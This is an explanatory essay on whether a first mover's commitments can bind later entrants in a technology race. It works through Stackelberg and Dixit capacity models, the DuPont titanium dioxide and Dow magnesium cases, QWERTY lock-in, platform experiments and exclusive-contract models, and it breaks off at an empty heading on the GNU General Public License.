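# Can a first mover's commitments bind later entrants in a technology race?

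## What a commitment is, and what it means to bind someone else

A commitment (sometimes called a "precommitment") is an act that removes some of a party's own later options or makes them less attractive to it. A general makes a commitment by burning the bridge behind his troops, and a firm makes one by signing a contract with a heavy penalty for backing out. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It matters for technology races because the first mover may hope to set the terms for later entrants.

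The first mover, or leader, is the party that acts before the others or reaches the technology before them. An entrant, or the follower in formal models, is any party that acts or enters later. Economists and strategists disagree about whether a first mover can bind entrants, partly because they use the word "bind" loosely.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...". His example is a man who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. If he says $16,000 is his limit, the seller knows he would pay more. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has constrained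 the seller only by making some of his own choices worse.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

A best reply is the action that serves a party best, given what the other has done or is likely to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each party, in which every plan is a best reply to the others. This definition is too broad for parties that move in turn, as a small game in *ECO316*, a set of university lecture slides (Osborne, 2017), shows.

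A challenger decides whether to enter an incumbent's market. If it stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters and the incumbent gives way, the challenger gets 2 and the incumbent gets 1. If it enters and the incumbent fights, both get 0. The incumbent wants the challenger to believe its threat to fight. But once the challenger has entered, the incumbent gets 0 from fighting and 1 from giving way, so the challenger ignores the threat and enters. If the incumbent had no option to give way, the challenger would get 0 for entering and 1 for staying out, so it would stay out. The incumbent would then get 2 instead of 1 because it had fewer options.

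A threat or promise is credible if its maker would still want to carry it out, or could not avoid doing so, when the time came. In the original game, "stay out" paired with "fight any entry" is a Nash equilibrium even though the threat is a bluff, because the incumbent never has to act on it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of plans in which every threat and promise is credible at every point of the game, including points the players never reach. Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in 1965. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, credits Schelling's work on commitment with inspiring it.

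### Two firms and one price

The standard model of first-mover commitment dates from 1934 and is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. Two firms sell the same good, which costs nothing to make. The price is 12 minus their total output. If the rival makes *q* units, a firm that makes *x* units earns *x*(12 − *q* − *x*). This is largest when *x* = (12 − *q*)/2, which is called the firm's best reply.

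Suppose first that the firms choose at the same time. Each makes 4, because that is its best reply when the other makes 4. The price is 4 and each earns 16. This is the simultaneous outcome, which economists call the Cournot outcome when firms compete on quantity.

Suppose instead that one firm commits to a quantity *q* and the entrant sees it before choosing. The entrant's best response is to produce (12 − *q*)/2. The price is then also (12 − *q*)/2, so the first firm earns *q*(12 − *q*)/2. The first firm can anticipate this, so it commits to 6, the quantity that maximizes its profit. The entrant produces 3, the price is 3, and the first firm earns 18 while the entrant earns 9. This is the Stackelberg outcome. The same formulas give the figures for other commitments.

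| First firm commits to | Entrant's best reply | Price | First firm earns | Entrant earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Commitment earns the first firm 2 more than it would otherwise have had, and it costs the entrant 7. The gain is also easy to throw away. At 8 units the first firm is back to 16, and to squeeze the entrant out entirely it would have to make 12 and earn nothing. (An entrant that must pay a fixed cost to set up will give up sooner, which is where arguments about deterring entry with large capacity begin.)

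### Why the first firm has to be stuck

Once the entrant has settled on 3 units, the first firm's best reply is to make 4.5 units rather than 6. Total output would be 7.5, the price would be 4.5, and the first firm would earn 20.25 instead of 18.

An entrant who foresees this will not choose 3. Its best reply to 4.5 is 3.75, to which the first firm would want to reply with 4.125. The adjustments keep shrinking until both firms settle at 4 and earn 16 each. Being free to seek an extra 2.25 at the end therefore lowers the first firm's profit by 2. In the textbook chapter *Commitment*, Heifetz (2012) generalizes that someone whose rivals are watching may gain a good deal by tying himself to an action he will later wish to change, while someone deciding alone never gains by it.

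So being early matters less than the phrase "first mover" suggests. Lecture notes from Open Yale Courses (2008) attribute the leader's advantage in this game to commitment and information, not to timing as such. A firm that announces its output in January but can revise it in June has not effectively moved first. If the entrant fixes its own output in March, it becomes the leader. It can then produce 6, and the early firm's best response is to cut back to 3.

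Real commitments are often partial. A company with a patent or a temporary monopoly can make investments that shape its later choices without fully settling them. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) models such a leader as one that first picks a range of actions and later chooses within that range. The leader can get at most the Stackelberg payoff. If the available ranges are intervals that do not overlap, it also gets at least its lowest simultaneous-move payoff. With more complicated ranges it can get less than that, so a partial commitment can leave it worse off than no commitment. In one of the paper's examples, the leader has to choose between two menus of output, and picks the one with a poor but predictable result because it fears what the entrant would expect of it after the other choice.

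### What a commitment cannot do

The first firm would most like to make 6 units while the entrant makes none, because the price would then be 6 and the first firm would earn 36. No commitment to an output can produce this result. If the first firm commits to 6 units, the entrant earns 9 by making 3 and nothing by staying out, so it makes 3. By choosing its own action, a first mover chooses among the entrant's best replies. It can change which action is in the entrant's interest, but it cannot make the entrant act against that interest.

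Even this overstates the power of commitment when the entrant has two equally good replies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a game in which the leader has two actions, A and B, and would earn 2 without commitment. If the leader commits to choosing at random, with A slightly less than half the time, the follower prefers the reply the leader wants, and the leader earns almost 3.5. At exactly one half, the follower is indifferent. Theorists usually assume that the follower then does what suits the leader, who earns 3.5. If the follower does the opposite, the leader earns 1.5, less than it would have earned without commitment.

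Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that such ties occur in almost every game where the leader's best commitment involves randomising. The follower has another reply that is just as good for itself and worse for the leader. In practice, the leader can adjust its commitment slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the reply the leader wants. In Garrido-Merchán's game, a leader that plays A 49 percent of the time earns 3.49 without relying on the follower to break a tie in its favour.

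Moving first can also be a disadvantage. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Both average zero if they choose at random, but a leader who must openly commit to heads or tails loses every time. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) uses this example to show that forced commitment can hurt. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the firm that moves second has the advantage when firms selling somewhat different goods compete on price instead of quantity. A leader who is free to randomise does at least as well as in any simultaneous equilibrium, as Garrido-Merchán notes, but this doesn't guarantee that it will do better than the entrant.

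### Three meanings of "bind"

**A commitment can change what the entrant wants to do**, as it does in the duopoly. The entrant is free to make 4 units, or 12, but it makes 3 because that is the most profitable choice when 6 are already on the market. This constraint is weaker than it looks, because if the entrant makes 4, it earns 8 instead of 9, while the first firm's earnings fall from 18 to 12. An entrant that cares a little about market share, or that miscalculates, can therefore hurt the leader a lot while losing little itself.

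**Restricting the entrant's options.** A first mover that controls the only source of a necessary material can make some actions impossible for the entrant. This is sometimes the strongest form of binding, but it can also give the entrant a commitment. Suppose the first firm could make every output below 6 impossible for the entrant, and both then chose at once. The entrant would make 6, the first firm's best response would be 3, and the entrant would earn the 18. Osborne quotes Sun Tzu's advice to leave a surrounded enemy a way out. Bizzotto and colleagues cite a related result by Pei (2016) that a player who can restrict an opponent's actions, but cannot reduce them to one, sometimes does best by not restricting them at all.

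**Exposing the entrant to punishment.** The entrant can take the action, and may well want to, but someone will punish it afterward. This kind of threat is the hardest to make credible. Suppose the first firm has not yet produced anything and warns that it will flood the market with 12 units if the entrant makes any. If the entrant makes 3 anyway, carrying out the threat drives the price to zero and earns the first firm nothing, while making 4.5 would earn it 20.25. Schelling observed that a party making such a threat has no incentive to carry it out either before the event or after. It needs something more, such as a reputation at stake or a contract with a third party.

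Laws, standards and licence terms forbid actions, but mostly they don't remove entrants' ability to take them. Drawing on the economist Leonid Hurwicz, Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes an institution as a set of rules that excludes actions people could still physically take. A chess player, for example, can grab her opponent's king, but the damage to her reputation outside the game deters her. On this account, a rule is enforceable when following it is each party's best reply if they expect the others to follow it too. Myerson adds that pointing to the courts doesn't fully explain enforcement, because judges and officials also need reasons to do their part.

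This condition is hard to meet for a first mover that wants to write the rules of a new technology. Garrido-Merchán treats choosing the rules as the extreme case of leadership, one step beyond choosing a move. But writing a rule down does not give entrants a reason to obey it. The rule has to work through their incentives, the options physically open to them, or a credible threat of punishment.

### What the argument takes for granted

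Schelling's house buyer wins because his commitment is irrevocable, the seller can see it, and the seller has not already made a commitment of his own. The duopoly depends on the same three conditions, and its numbers measure how much each one matters.

If the entrant cannot see the first firm's output, it has to guess. The first firm knows that making 6 will not change the guess, so it has no reason to do so, and both firms go back to 4. Garrido-Merchán writes that a leader whose strategy the follower cannot observe is "not a leader". In a more realistic case, the entrant sees the commitment but may misread it.

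The first mover must also be unable to undo what it has done, or able to do so only at a large loss. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that commitments which can be reversed with little loss will not draw large concessions. In the duopoly, the first firm gains 2.25 by abandoning 6 once the entrant has settled on 3, so a penalty smaller than that will not keep it at 6. Contracts have a further weakness. Schelling saw that, in his own example, the seller can find the third party and pay him a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

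Finally, the commitment has to come before the entrant makes its own. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by post, each able to make an offer final by signing it. If both sign before the other's letter arrives, they are committed to incompatible prices and there is no sale. Likewise, if two firms each commit irrevocably to 6 units, total output is 12, the price is zero, and neither earns anything.

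## The view that an irreversible first move constrains entrants

A first mover can meet all three conditions at once by making an irreversible investment, such as building a factory. Rivals can see the factory, the owner cannot recover its cost, and it is finished before any entrant starts building. On this view, the leader changes the market that later entrants will face, and they adjust to it in their own interest, so the leader needs no treaty or court to bind them.

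### Threats, promises and the last clear chance

Schelling's essay on bargaining became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He recalled in 1993 that he had thought of the idea of commitment in graduate school and then seen it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

A plain commitment fixes what a party will do regardless of what the others do. A threat ties a harmful response to something the other side might do, and a promise ties a reward to it. A party whose threat works doesn't have to carry it out, but a party whose promise works has to deliver the reward.

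A threat needs no commitment behind it if its maker would want to carry it out anyway, as a firm might when it says it will match a competitor's price cut. Other threats work only if their maker first changes its own incentives, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet. An irreversible investment can do this. Once the money is spent, running the factory at full capacity may be the owner's best option, and the owner then only has to let the entrant see the factory.

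Schelling compared commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who could still have prevented an accident. If one driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other sees this, the other has to yield. An entrant can use the same reasoning to defend itself. Schelling advised anyone who expects a threat to do what the threat is meant to prevent before the threat arrives. For example, an incumbent's new plant cannot deter an entrant that has already paid for its own.

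### Idle capacity as a threat

Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that existing firms keep newcomers out by holding enough capacity to make entry unprofitable. They need not use all of this capacity while newcomers stay out. The capacity deters entry partly because the investment in it is irreversible.

The duopoly from the previous section can illustrate this, with two changes. The price is still 12 minus total output and running a plant still costs nothing, but each unit of capacity now costs 3, and the entrant must also pay a one-off set-up cost, say 1. If the incumbent has 7 units of capacity and is certain to use them all, the entrant's best reply is to make 1 unit. The price is then 4, and the entrant earns 1 after paying for its capacity, which only just covers its set-up cost, so it has no reason to enter. If the entrant stays out, the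 incumbent makes 6 units, leaves the seventh unit of capacity idle and earns 15, which is 36 in revenue minus 21 for capacity.

In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979, published in a journal in 1980), Dixit considered how an incumbent's investment affects what a prospective entrant expects to happen after it enters. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* describe the resulting game in three stages: the incumbent builds capacity, the entrant decides whether to enter, and the firms compete. After entry, the incumbent can add capacity but cannot reduce it.

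In this game, the incumbent's threat to produce 7 units is a bluff, because if the entrant makes 1 unit, the incumbent does best by cutting its output to 5.5. An entrant that foresees the cut will make more than 1, and the two firms settle at 5 units for the incumbent and 2 for the entrant. At the resulting price of 5, the entrant earns 4 before its set-up cost and 3 after it, so it enters. The incumbent has two idle units of capacity and earns 4, which is revenue of 25 less costs of 21. Schelling remarked that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe, and the threat to produce 7 is too large by that test.

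### How much capacity is credible

Suppose the incumbent has no head start, so both firms must still pay 3 for every unit they make. Each then makes 3 units, the price is 6 and each earns 9. The outcome is the same if the incumbent builds less than 3 in advance, because it will add the rest once the entrant arrives.

Suppose the incumbent builds 4 units of capacity. The entrant's best reply is to make 2.5. Against 2.5, the incumbent would want to make 4.75 if capacity were free and 3.25 if it had to pay for every unit. Its existing capacity is effectively free because it is already paid for, but any more would cost 3 a unit, so it uses all 4 and buys no more. The same holds for any capacity between 3 and 5. Any capacity above 5 would sit idle after entry, so the entrant can ignore it.

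| Capacity built in advance | Used after entry | Entrant makes | Price | Incumbent earns | Entrant earns before set-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5.25 | 10.13 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The effect depends on the entrant's set-up cost. If the cost is above 9, the entrant stays out even when nobody has a head start. If it is below 4, the entrant enters regardless of what the incumbent has built. If it is between 4 and 9, the incumbent can turn it into a barrier.

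Deterring entry can cost the incumbent very little. A monopolist with no potential rivals would build 4.5 units and earn 20.25, and that output alone keeps out any entrant whose set-up cost is more than 5.06. If the set-up cost is 4.5, the incumbent has to build about 4.76 units to deter entry. Its profit falls only to about 20.18, compared with 10.13 at best if it let the entrant in. If the set-up cost is too low for deterrence, the incumbent still gains by building 4.5 units, because the entrant then makes only 2.25 units instead of 3.

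The rule that idle capacity deters nobody has exceptions. According to *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer showed in 1985 that idle capacity can deter entry if the demand curve bends so sharply that a firm's best reply to a rival's expansion is to expand as well. Robles (2000), in *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity*, found another exception in growing markets. Suppose the price is 12 minus output this year and 15 minus output next year. After entry, the incumbent would use 5 units this year and 6 next year. A sixth unit would be idle if the entrant came this year, but an entrant that plans to stay has to expect the incumbent to use it next year.

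The results also depend on how irreversible the investment is. If the incumbent could resell its capacity for the full 3 a unit, using it would cost as much as buying it new, and the head start would give it no advantage. If it could resell for 1.5, it could credibly threaten to produce at most 4 units. The entrant would then earn 6.25, so the investment could deter entry only if set-up costs were between 6.25 and 9. General-purpose equipment with a good second-hand market is therefore a poor commitment, even if it is expensive.

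Schmalensee (1981) slightly modified Dixit's model and showed that, if the demand curve is straight or bows outward, the monopoly profits an incumbent can shield from entry are worth at most the capital cost of one plant of the smallest efficient size. He concluded that entry barriers based on economies of scale are generally unimportant. The bound still allows large barriers in technologies where even the smallest efficient plant is very expensive.

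### When moving first is a disadvantage

So far the incumbent has gained because the entrant shrinks when the incumbent expands. In price competition, however, the entrant usually responds to an incumbent's price cut by cutting its own price. Suppose two firms sell similar products and have no costs, and each firm's unit sales equal 4 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 4, sell 4 units and earn 16.

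If one firm can commit to a price first, it does best to charge 6, and the entrant's best reply is 5. The leader sells 3 units and earns 18, the same as it earned as the leader in the original quantity game. The entrant sells 5 units and earns 25, compared with 9 in the quantity game. Because the leader's price is high, the entrant can raise its own price and still undercut the leader. Both firms earn more than they would if they set prices simultaneously, but each would rather be the follower.

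Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that when two identical firms move in turn, the leader earns more than the follower if each firm's best response to a larger action by the other is a smaller action of its own. The follower earns more if the best response is a larger action. An irreversible first move can therefore change what the entrant does and still leave the entrant earning more than the first mover.

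An entrant's capacity can also constrain the incumbent. *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* adds to Dixit's model a fixed cost that a firm can avoid by shutting down. The entrant can then drive the incumbent out of the market by committing to enough capacity. To prevent this, the incumbent typically has to start with less capacity than it otherwise would, and the higher the avoidable cost, the more it has to hold back.

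### Buying up the entrant's way in

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist has a strong reason to patent possible substitutes for its own product before an entrant can, even if it never plans to make them. In the capacity example, the incumbent earns 20.25 if it is alone. Suppose a patent would let an entrant compete on equal terms, with each firm then earning 9. The patent is worth 9 to the entrant but 11.25 to the incumbent, whose profit would fall from 20.25 to 9 if the entrant got it. The incumbent can therefore outbid the entrant for the patent and leave it unused.

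The incumbent wins because competition reduces the firms' combined profit, in this case from 20.25 to 18, so the incumbent has more to lose than the entrant has to gain. But this works only if the incumbent can block every route to entry. If either of two independent patents would let the entrant in, the incumbent has to outbid it for both. It would pay at least 18 to protect 11.25 in profit, so it does better to allow entry. Pre-emptive patenting is therefore most plausible where a technology has a single bottleneck and the first mover identifies it before its rivals do.

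### Partial commitments

As Bizzotto and colleagues note, Spence's incumbent makes only a partial commitment, because it can later leave some of its capacity unused. Even a crude partial commitment can capture most of the benefit. Suppose the leader in the original duopoly, where capacity is free, can commit only to making "at least 7" or "less than 7". If it chooses "at least 7", it will make exactly 7, because it would make less if it could. The entrant then makes 2.5, and the leader earns 17.5. If the leader chooses "less than 7", it will go back to making 4 and earn 16. It therefore chooses "at least 7" and gets three quarters of the gain that an exact commitment to 6 would bring. If the dividing line were at 9 instead, the higher range would earn it only 13.5, so it would choose the lower range and earn 16.

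A badly shaped commitment can reduce the leader's profit. In Bizzotto and colleagues' example of a leader with two menus of output, the leader earns about a third less than it would with no commitment. This can happen because each firm in the example reacts strongly to the other. In the original duopoly, where a firm cuts its output by only half a unit for each unit its rival adds, their results imply that the leader can never earn less than 16.

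A first mover can also commit gradually. Ruble (2019), in *Preemption with an endogenously sunk cost*, imagines two entrepreneurs who plan competing railways between the same cities while the cost of building falls. One route crosses farmland, where neighbours spread news of each new section of track to both cities, while the other crosses empty country, where nobody sees the track until the line opens.

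The entrepreneur on the farmland route can use this visibility. The more track the entrepreneur has laid, the less there is left to pay for, and the sooner the line would be finished even if the rival opened first. The rival could then expect only a short monopoly from rushing ahead, so it waits. The entrepreneur's best plan is to lay just enough track at each moment to keep the rival waiting, then complete the rest all at once. Ruble suggests that the same analysis applies to research when one firm works in public and the other in secret. But the entrepreneur gains only a period of monopoly, because the rival still builds its own line later, at the time that suits a second entrant.

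### DuPont and titanium dioxide

In the 1970s, the American chemical company DuPont pursued a strategy close to Dixit's model in the market for titanium dioxide, the pigment that makes paint, paper and plastics white. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, accused DuPont of trying to monopolize the market, so its *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1980) contain a detailed account of it.

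DuPont had learned to make the pigment from ilmenite, a cheap low-grade ore, using chlorine. The company finished its first plant of this kind in 1948 but took until 1951 to overcome problems with the process. Its rivals either used an older process based on sulfuric acid or fed a purer ore, rutile, into a chlorine process. For most of the 1960s no method had a significant cost advantage. Then the price of rutile rose sharply, and new environmental rules forced the users of sulfuric acid to spend heavily on pollution control. By early 1972 DuPont had much lower costs than anyone else.

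That year it decided to expand two plants, plan a large new one, and keep refusing to license its process. It expected to supply all the growth in American demand through the 1980s and to hold about 65 percent of the market by 1985. It reviewed the strategy during the 1975 recession and went ahead, choosing De Lisle, Mississippi, for the new plant. Its market share rose from about 30 percent in 1972 to 42 percent in 1977. No competitor had begun an expansion programme since 1970, and several had closed plants.

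These events fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. DuPont's rivals would have had good reasons not to expand even if DuPont had built nothing. Their costs had risen, and total consumption in 1977 was about the same as in 1972. The Commission's lawyers argued, however, that the expansion itself kept competitors from building the large plants in which they could have learned to use the cheaper ore. If so, DuPont was protecting a lead in know-how as well as capacity. DuPont replied that its competitors were large, experienced companies that were free to develop the process themselves.

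A government may be able to reverse an investment that the owner cannot. When the Commission brought its case against DuPont, it proposed making the company sell the De Lisle plant and one of its older plants, and license its know-how without royalties. The Commission dismissed the complaint in October 1980, finding that DuPont's conduct was reasonable given its technology and opportunities.

### Evidence from other industries

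Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, examined whether incumbents in 38 chemical product industries built excess capacity to keep entrants out. He estimated statistical models of when firms invest, including logit models, and studied individual cases. He found that incumbents rarely built capacity for this purpose and generally invested in much the same way as entrants.

This is strong evidence against Spence's version of the theory. It is weaker evidence against Dixit's, in which an incumbent that deters entry has no idle capacity. In the worked example, the incumbent often deters the entrant with the same capacity a monopolist would have chosen. The similarity between incumbents and entrants is harder for Dixit's version to explain, since a firm that gains from moving first should sometimes build more than it otherwise would.

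Another Lieberman study, *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (1987), examined 39 industries and found that incumbents in the highly concentrated ones invested faster after a newcomer entered than before. In Dixit's model, an incumbent that has committed properly has no reason to add capacity after entry, so these firms seem to have been responding to entry more than pre-empting it.

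Gilbert and Lieberman (1987), in *Investment and Coordination in Oligopolistic Industries*, studied 24 chemical products and found that when one firm invested, its rivals became less likely to expand, but only temporarily. Large firms tended to maintain their market shares rather than permanently increase them. Gilbert and Lieberman concluded that pre-emptive investment mainly helps a firm avoid building at the same time as its rivals.

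The clearest case of successful deterrence comes from the magnesium industry. *The Magnesium Industry in Transition* (Lieberman, 2000) traces the history of Dow Chemical, which dominated American production for decades. When several firms announced plans to enter in the 1960s, Dow publicized its spare capacity, kept its price slightly below the production cost of a small plant, and committed itself to six years of gradual price cuts for aluminium makers, who were the most capable potential entrants. Large-scale entry did not happen, but Dow's tactics were probably not the only reason, since the two start-ups that did enter had serious technical problems.

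During the Second World War, the US government had built much of the spare capacity behind Dow's commitment, and Lieberman notes that Dow never built such capacity when it had to bear the whole cost. An incumbent that inherits capacity cheaply can use it to threaten entrants even when building it at full cost would not be worthwhile.

Dow ended the price programme in 1971, and by 1972 growing demand had absorbed all of its spare capacity. In 1974 it doubled the price of magnesium ingot. Alcoa, one of the aluminium companies Dow had tried to keep out, opened its own magnesium plant in 1976. Dow chose high prices over new investment, and this was profitable for more than a decade. But tariffs fell, know-how spread, and producers in Canada and the former Soviet Union began to export to the United States. Dow left the industry in November 1998, after lightning and floods had damaged its last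 magnesium plant.

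## The view that entrants are bound by the standards, contracts and licences they inherit

Dow could hold off entrants to the magnesium industry only while it had spare capacity to threaten them with. A standard, contract or licence can last longer, because the first mover sets it once and entrants have to deal with it whenever they arrive. A typewriter company starting up in 1900, for example, had to sell to typists who had already trained on another company's keyboard.

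### How a small lead becomes permanent

Some technologies become more attractive as more people use them, a property economists call increasing returns to adoption. This can produce lock-in, where later users keep to an early choice because they would lose too much by switching on their own. The standard model comes from the economist Brian Arthur, who set out an early version in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published the best-known version in 1989.

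Suppose that users arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them have a natural preference for B. Such a user gets 8 plus the number of A's existing users from choosing A, and 10 plus the number of B's existing users from choosing B. The other half have the opposite tastes. If A has five users and B has four, a user who prefers B compares 13 with 14 and chooses B. If A has seven users and B has four, the comparison is 15 with 14, and even this user chooses A. (A lead of two produces a tie, and I will suppose that users then follow their own taste.)

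Once A is three users ahead, everyone who arrives chooses it and the lead only grows.

Until one side is three users ahead, the first mover's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one, depending on who arrives next. The outcome therefore depends on luck, but the first mover can improve its odds by signing up a few users before its rival appears.

| A's head start in users | Chance that A wins the market | Average number of further users before lock-in |
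|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 8 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

The result gets harder to undo with time. When A leads by three, a subsidy of just over 1 would persuade the next user who prefers B to choose it. When A leads by 100, the subsidy has to exceed 98. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies have no effect on a market that has locked in.

Arthur's model leaves out strategy, however. Anyone may use either technology, nobody owns them or sets their price, and users consider only how many people have already chosen each one. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, argued that these assumptions produce much of the lock-in. They used an example from Arthur's 1989 article in which technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten users, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3. Users who consider only present value all choose A, although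 with 100 users B would be worth 34 to the next user and A only 20.

Liebowitz and Margolis replied that an owner of B could pay early users to choose it. In this example the first user would need a payment of 6, the next slightly less, and the twenty-first nothing. The payments would total about 63, which is little compared with an eventual advantage of 14 per user. A's owner could pay users too, but would have less to gain. And if users could foresee that a hundred others would follow them, they would choose B without being paid.

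### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the layout of the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his machine to stop its type bars from jamming. E. Remington and Sons began manufacturing the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. In the boom that followed, rivals brought out typewriters without type bars, some with a more sensible layout. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those machines began offering QWERTY as well.

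David's explanation depends on touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s. Typists learned it on Remington's layout from the beginning. Employers wanted machines that typists could already use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Retraining a typist was expensive, but a manufacturer could rearrange its keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted to the typists.

David also argued that the industry had standardized on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the Dvorak layout, patented in 1932, made typists fast enough to repay the cost of retraining them within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They later pointed out that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who invented the rival layout, had supervised the Navy study. Some other experiments favoured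 the Dvorak layout, but only by about 2 to 6 percent.

This dispute is about whether lock-in is inefficient, but a first mover cares more about whether entrants conform. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often persist, and deny only that markets get stuck with mistakes that people could feasibly correct. The typewriter makers conformed to a layout they had not chosen. But a first mover can set a standard and still lose the market. Rivals that adopted QWERTY gained access to all the typists who had trained on Remington's machines, so their conformity did little for Remington.

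A first mover can also fail to set the standard. Sony's Betamax video recorders had a two-year head start over VHS, but VHS offered longer recording times, and home users quickly moved to it.

### Lock-in in the laboratory

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tried to produce lock-in in an experiment summarized by HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked. Eighty people played in groups of four, choosing repeatedly between two platforms, one of which was better for everyone if they all used it. Each market lasted 15 rounds, and in the first five only one platform was available, usually the worse one. Every market still ended up on the better platform.

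Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 48 students and got much the same result. The game has two types of player, like buyers and sellers, with two of each. In one version, each player earns 9 if all four choose the better platform and 7 if all four choose the worse one. With another 60 students, they changed one payoff, raising the amount a lone seller could earn with two buyers on the worse platform from 8 to 19. This should not have mattered, since the second seller would still do better by joining the other three or by moving the whole market to the better platform.

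But the better platform's share fell below 30 percent in the final ten rounds, compared with more than 80 percent under the original payoffs.

Starting with the worse platform also made players about 10 percentage points less likely to choose the better one later, but the groups did not lock in to the worse platform. With the changed payoff, 27 percent of players switched from one round to the next, so most markets never settled. Players in both experiments could change platform every round without retraining or scrapping anything, so neither experiment includes the burden of switching that kept typists on QWERTY. The results suggest that a head start is a weak constraint unless users would have to give something up by leaving.

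### A contract that the entrant never signed

A first mover can create such a cost by contract. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1987 how an incumbent and its customer can agree on terms that harm an entrant outside the agreement. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* work through a simple case.

A buyer wants one unit of a good and values it at 1. The incumbent can make it for 1/2. An entrant may appear later, and its cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Without a contract, an entrant whose cost is below 1/2 undercuts the incumbent and sells at 1/2; otherwise, the incumbent sells at 1. The chance of entry is therefore 1/2, and the buyer gains 1/4 on average.

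Now suppose that, before the entrant appears, the buyer agrees to pay the incumbent 3/4 for the good, or 1/2 in damages for buying elsewhere. The buyer gains 1/4 either way, so it has no reason to refuse. To win the sale, the entrant can charge no more than 1/4, because the buyer must also pay the damages. Only an entrant whose cost is below 1/4 can do this, so the chance of entry falls to 1/4.

| Average gain | Without the contract | With the contract |
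|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 8/32 | 8/32 |
| Incumbent | 8/32 | 10/32 |
| Entrant | 4/32 | 1/32 |
| Total | 20/32 | 19/32 |

The entrant loses 3/32, of which the incumbent receives 2/32. The remaining 1/32 is waste, which arises when the contract keeps out an entrant that could have made the good more cheaply.

The contract's effect on entry depends on the size of the damages. If they were 1/4, the profit the incumbent loses when the buyer leaves, the chance of entry would still be 1/2. At 3/4 they would exclude every entrant, but the incumbent would earn only 8/32, the same as without a contract. The incumbent does best at 1/2, where it keeps out some entrants and collects damages when the most efficient ones enter. Courts in many common-law countries refuse to enforce damages that are out of proportion to the injured party's legitimate interests, which limits this strategy.

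Renegotiation is another limit. Suppose an entrant has a cost of 0.4. Under the contract it cannot sell, but the incumbent could agree to cut the damages to 0.3. The entrant could then charge 0.43, the buyer would pay 0.73 in total instead of 0.75, and the incumbent would receive 0.3 instead of its usual profit of 0.25. All three would be better off. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, showed that Aghion and Bolton's result no longer holds when such deals are possible. It holds again if the incumbent can also invest in advance to serve the buyer and the entrant has market power.

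When there are many buyers, an incumbent can exploit their inability to coordinate. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, imagined a market of 100 customers in which a new seller needs at least 15 to survive. If 86 sign exclusive contracts, only 14 remain, so nobody enters. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, so the incumbent may get the signatures very cheaply. Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser (2017), in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers*, found that when no single buyer is large enough to decide whether entry succeeds, an incumbent can profitably use break-up fees to keep out even a much more efficient entrant.

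### The GNU General Public License

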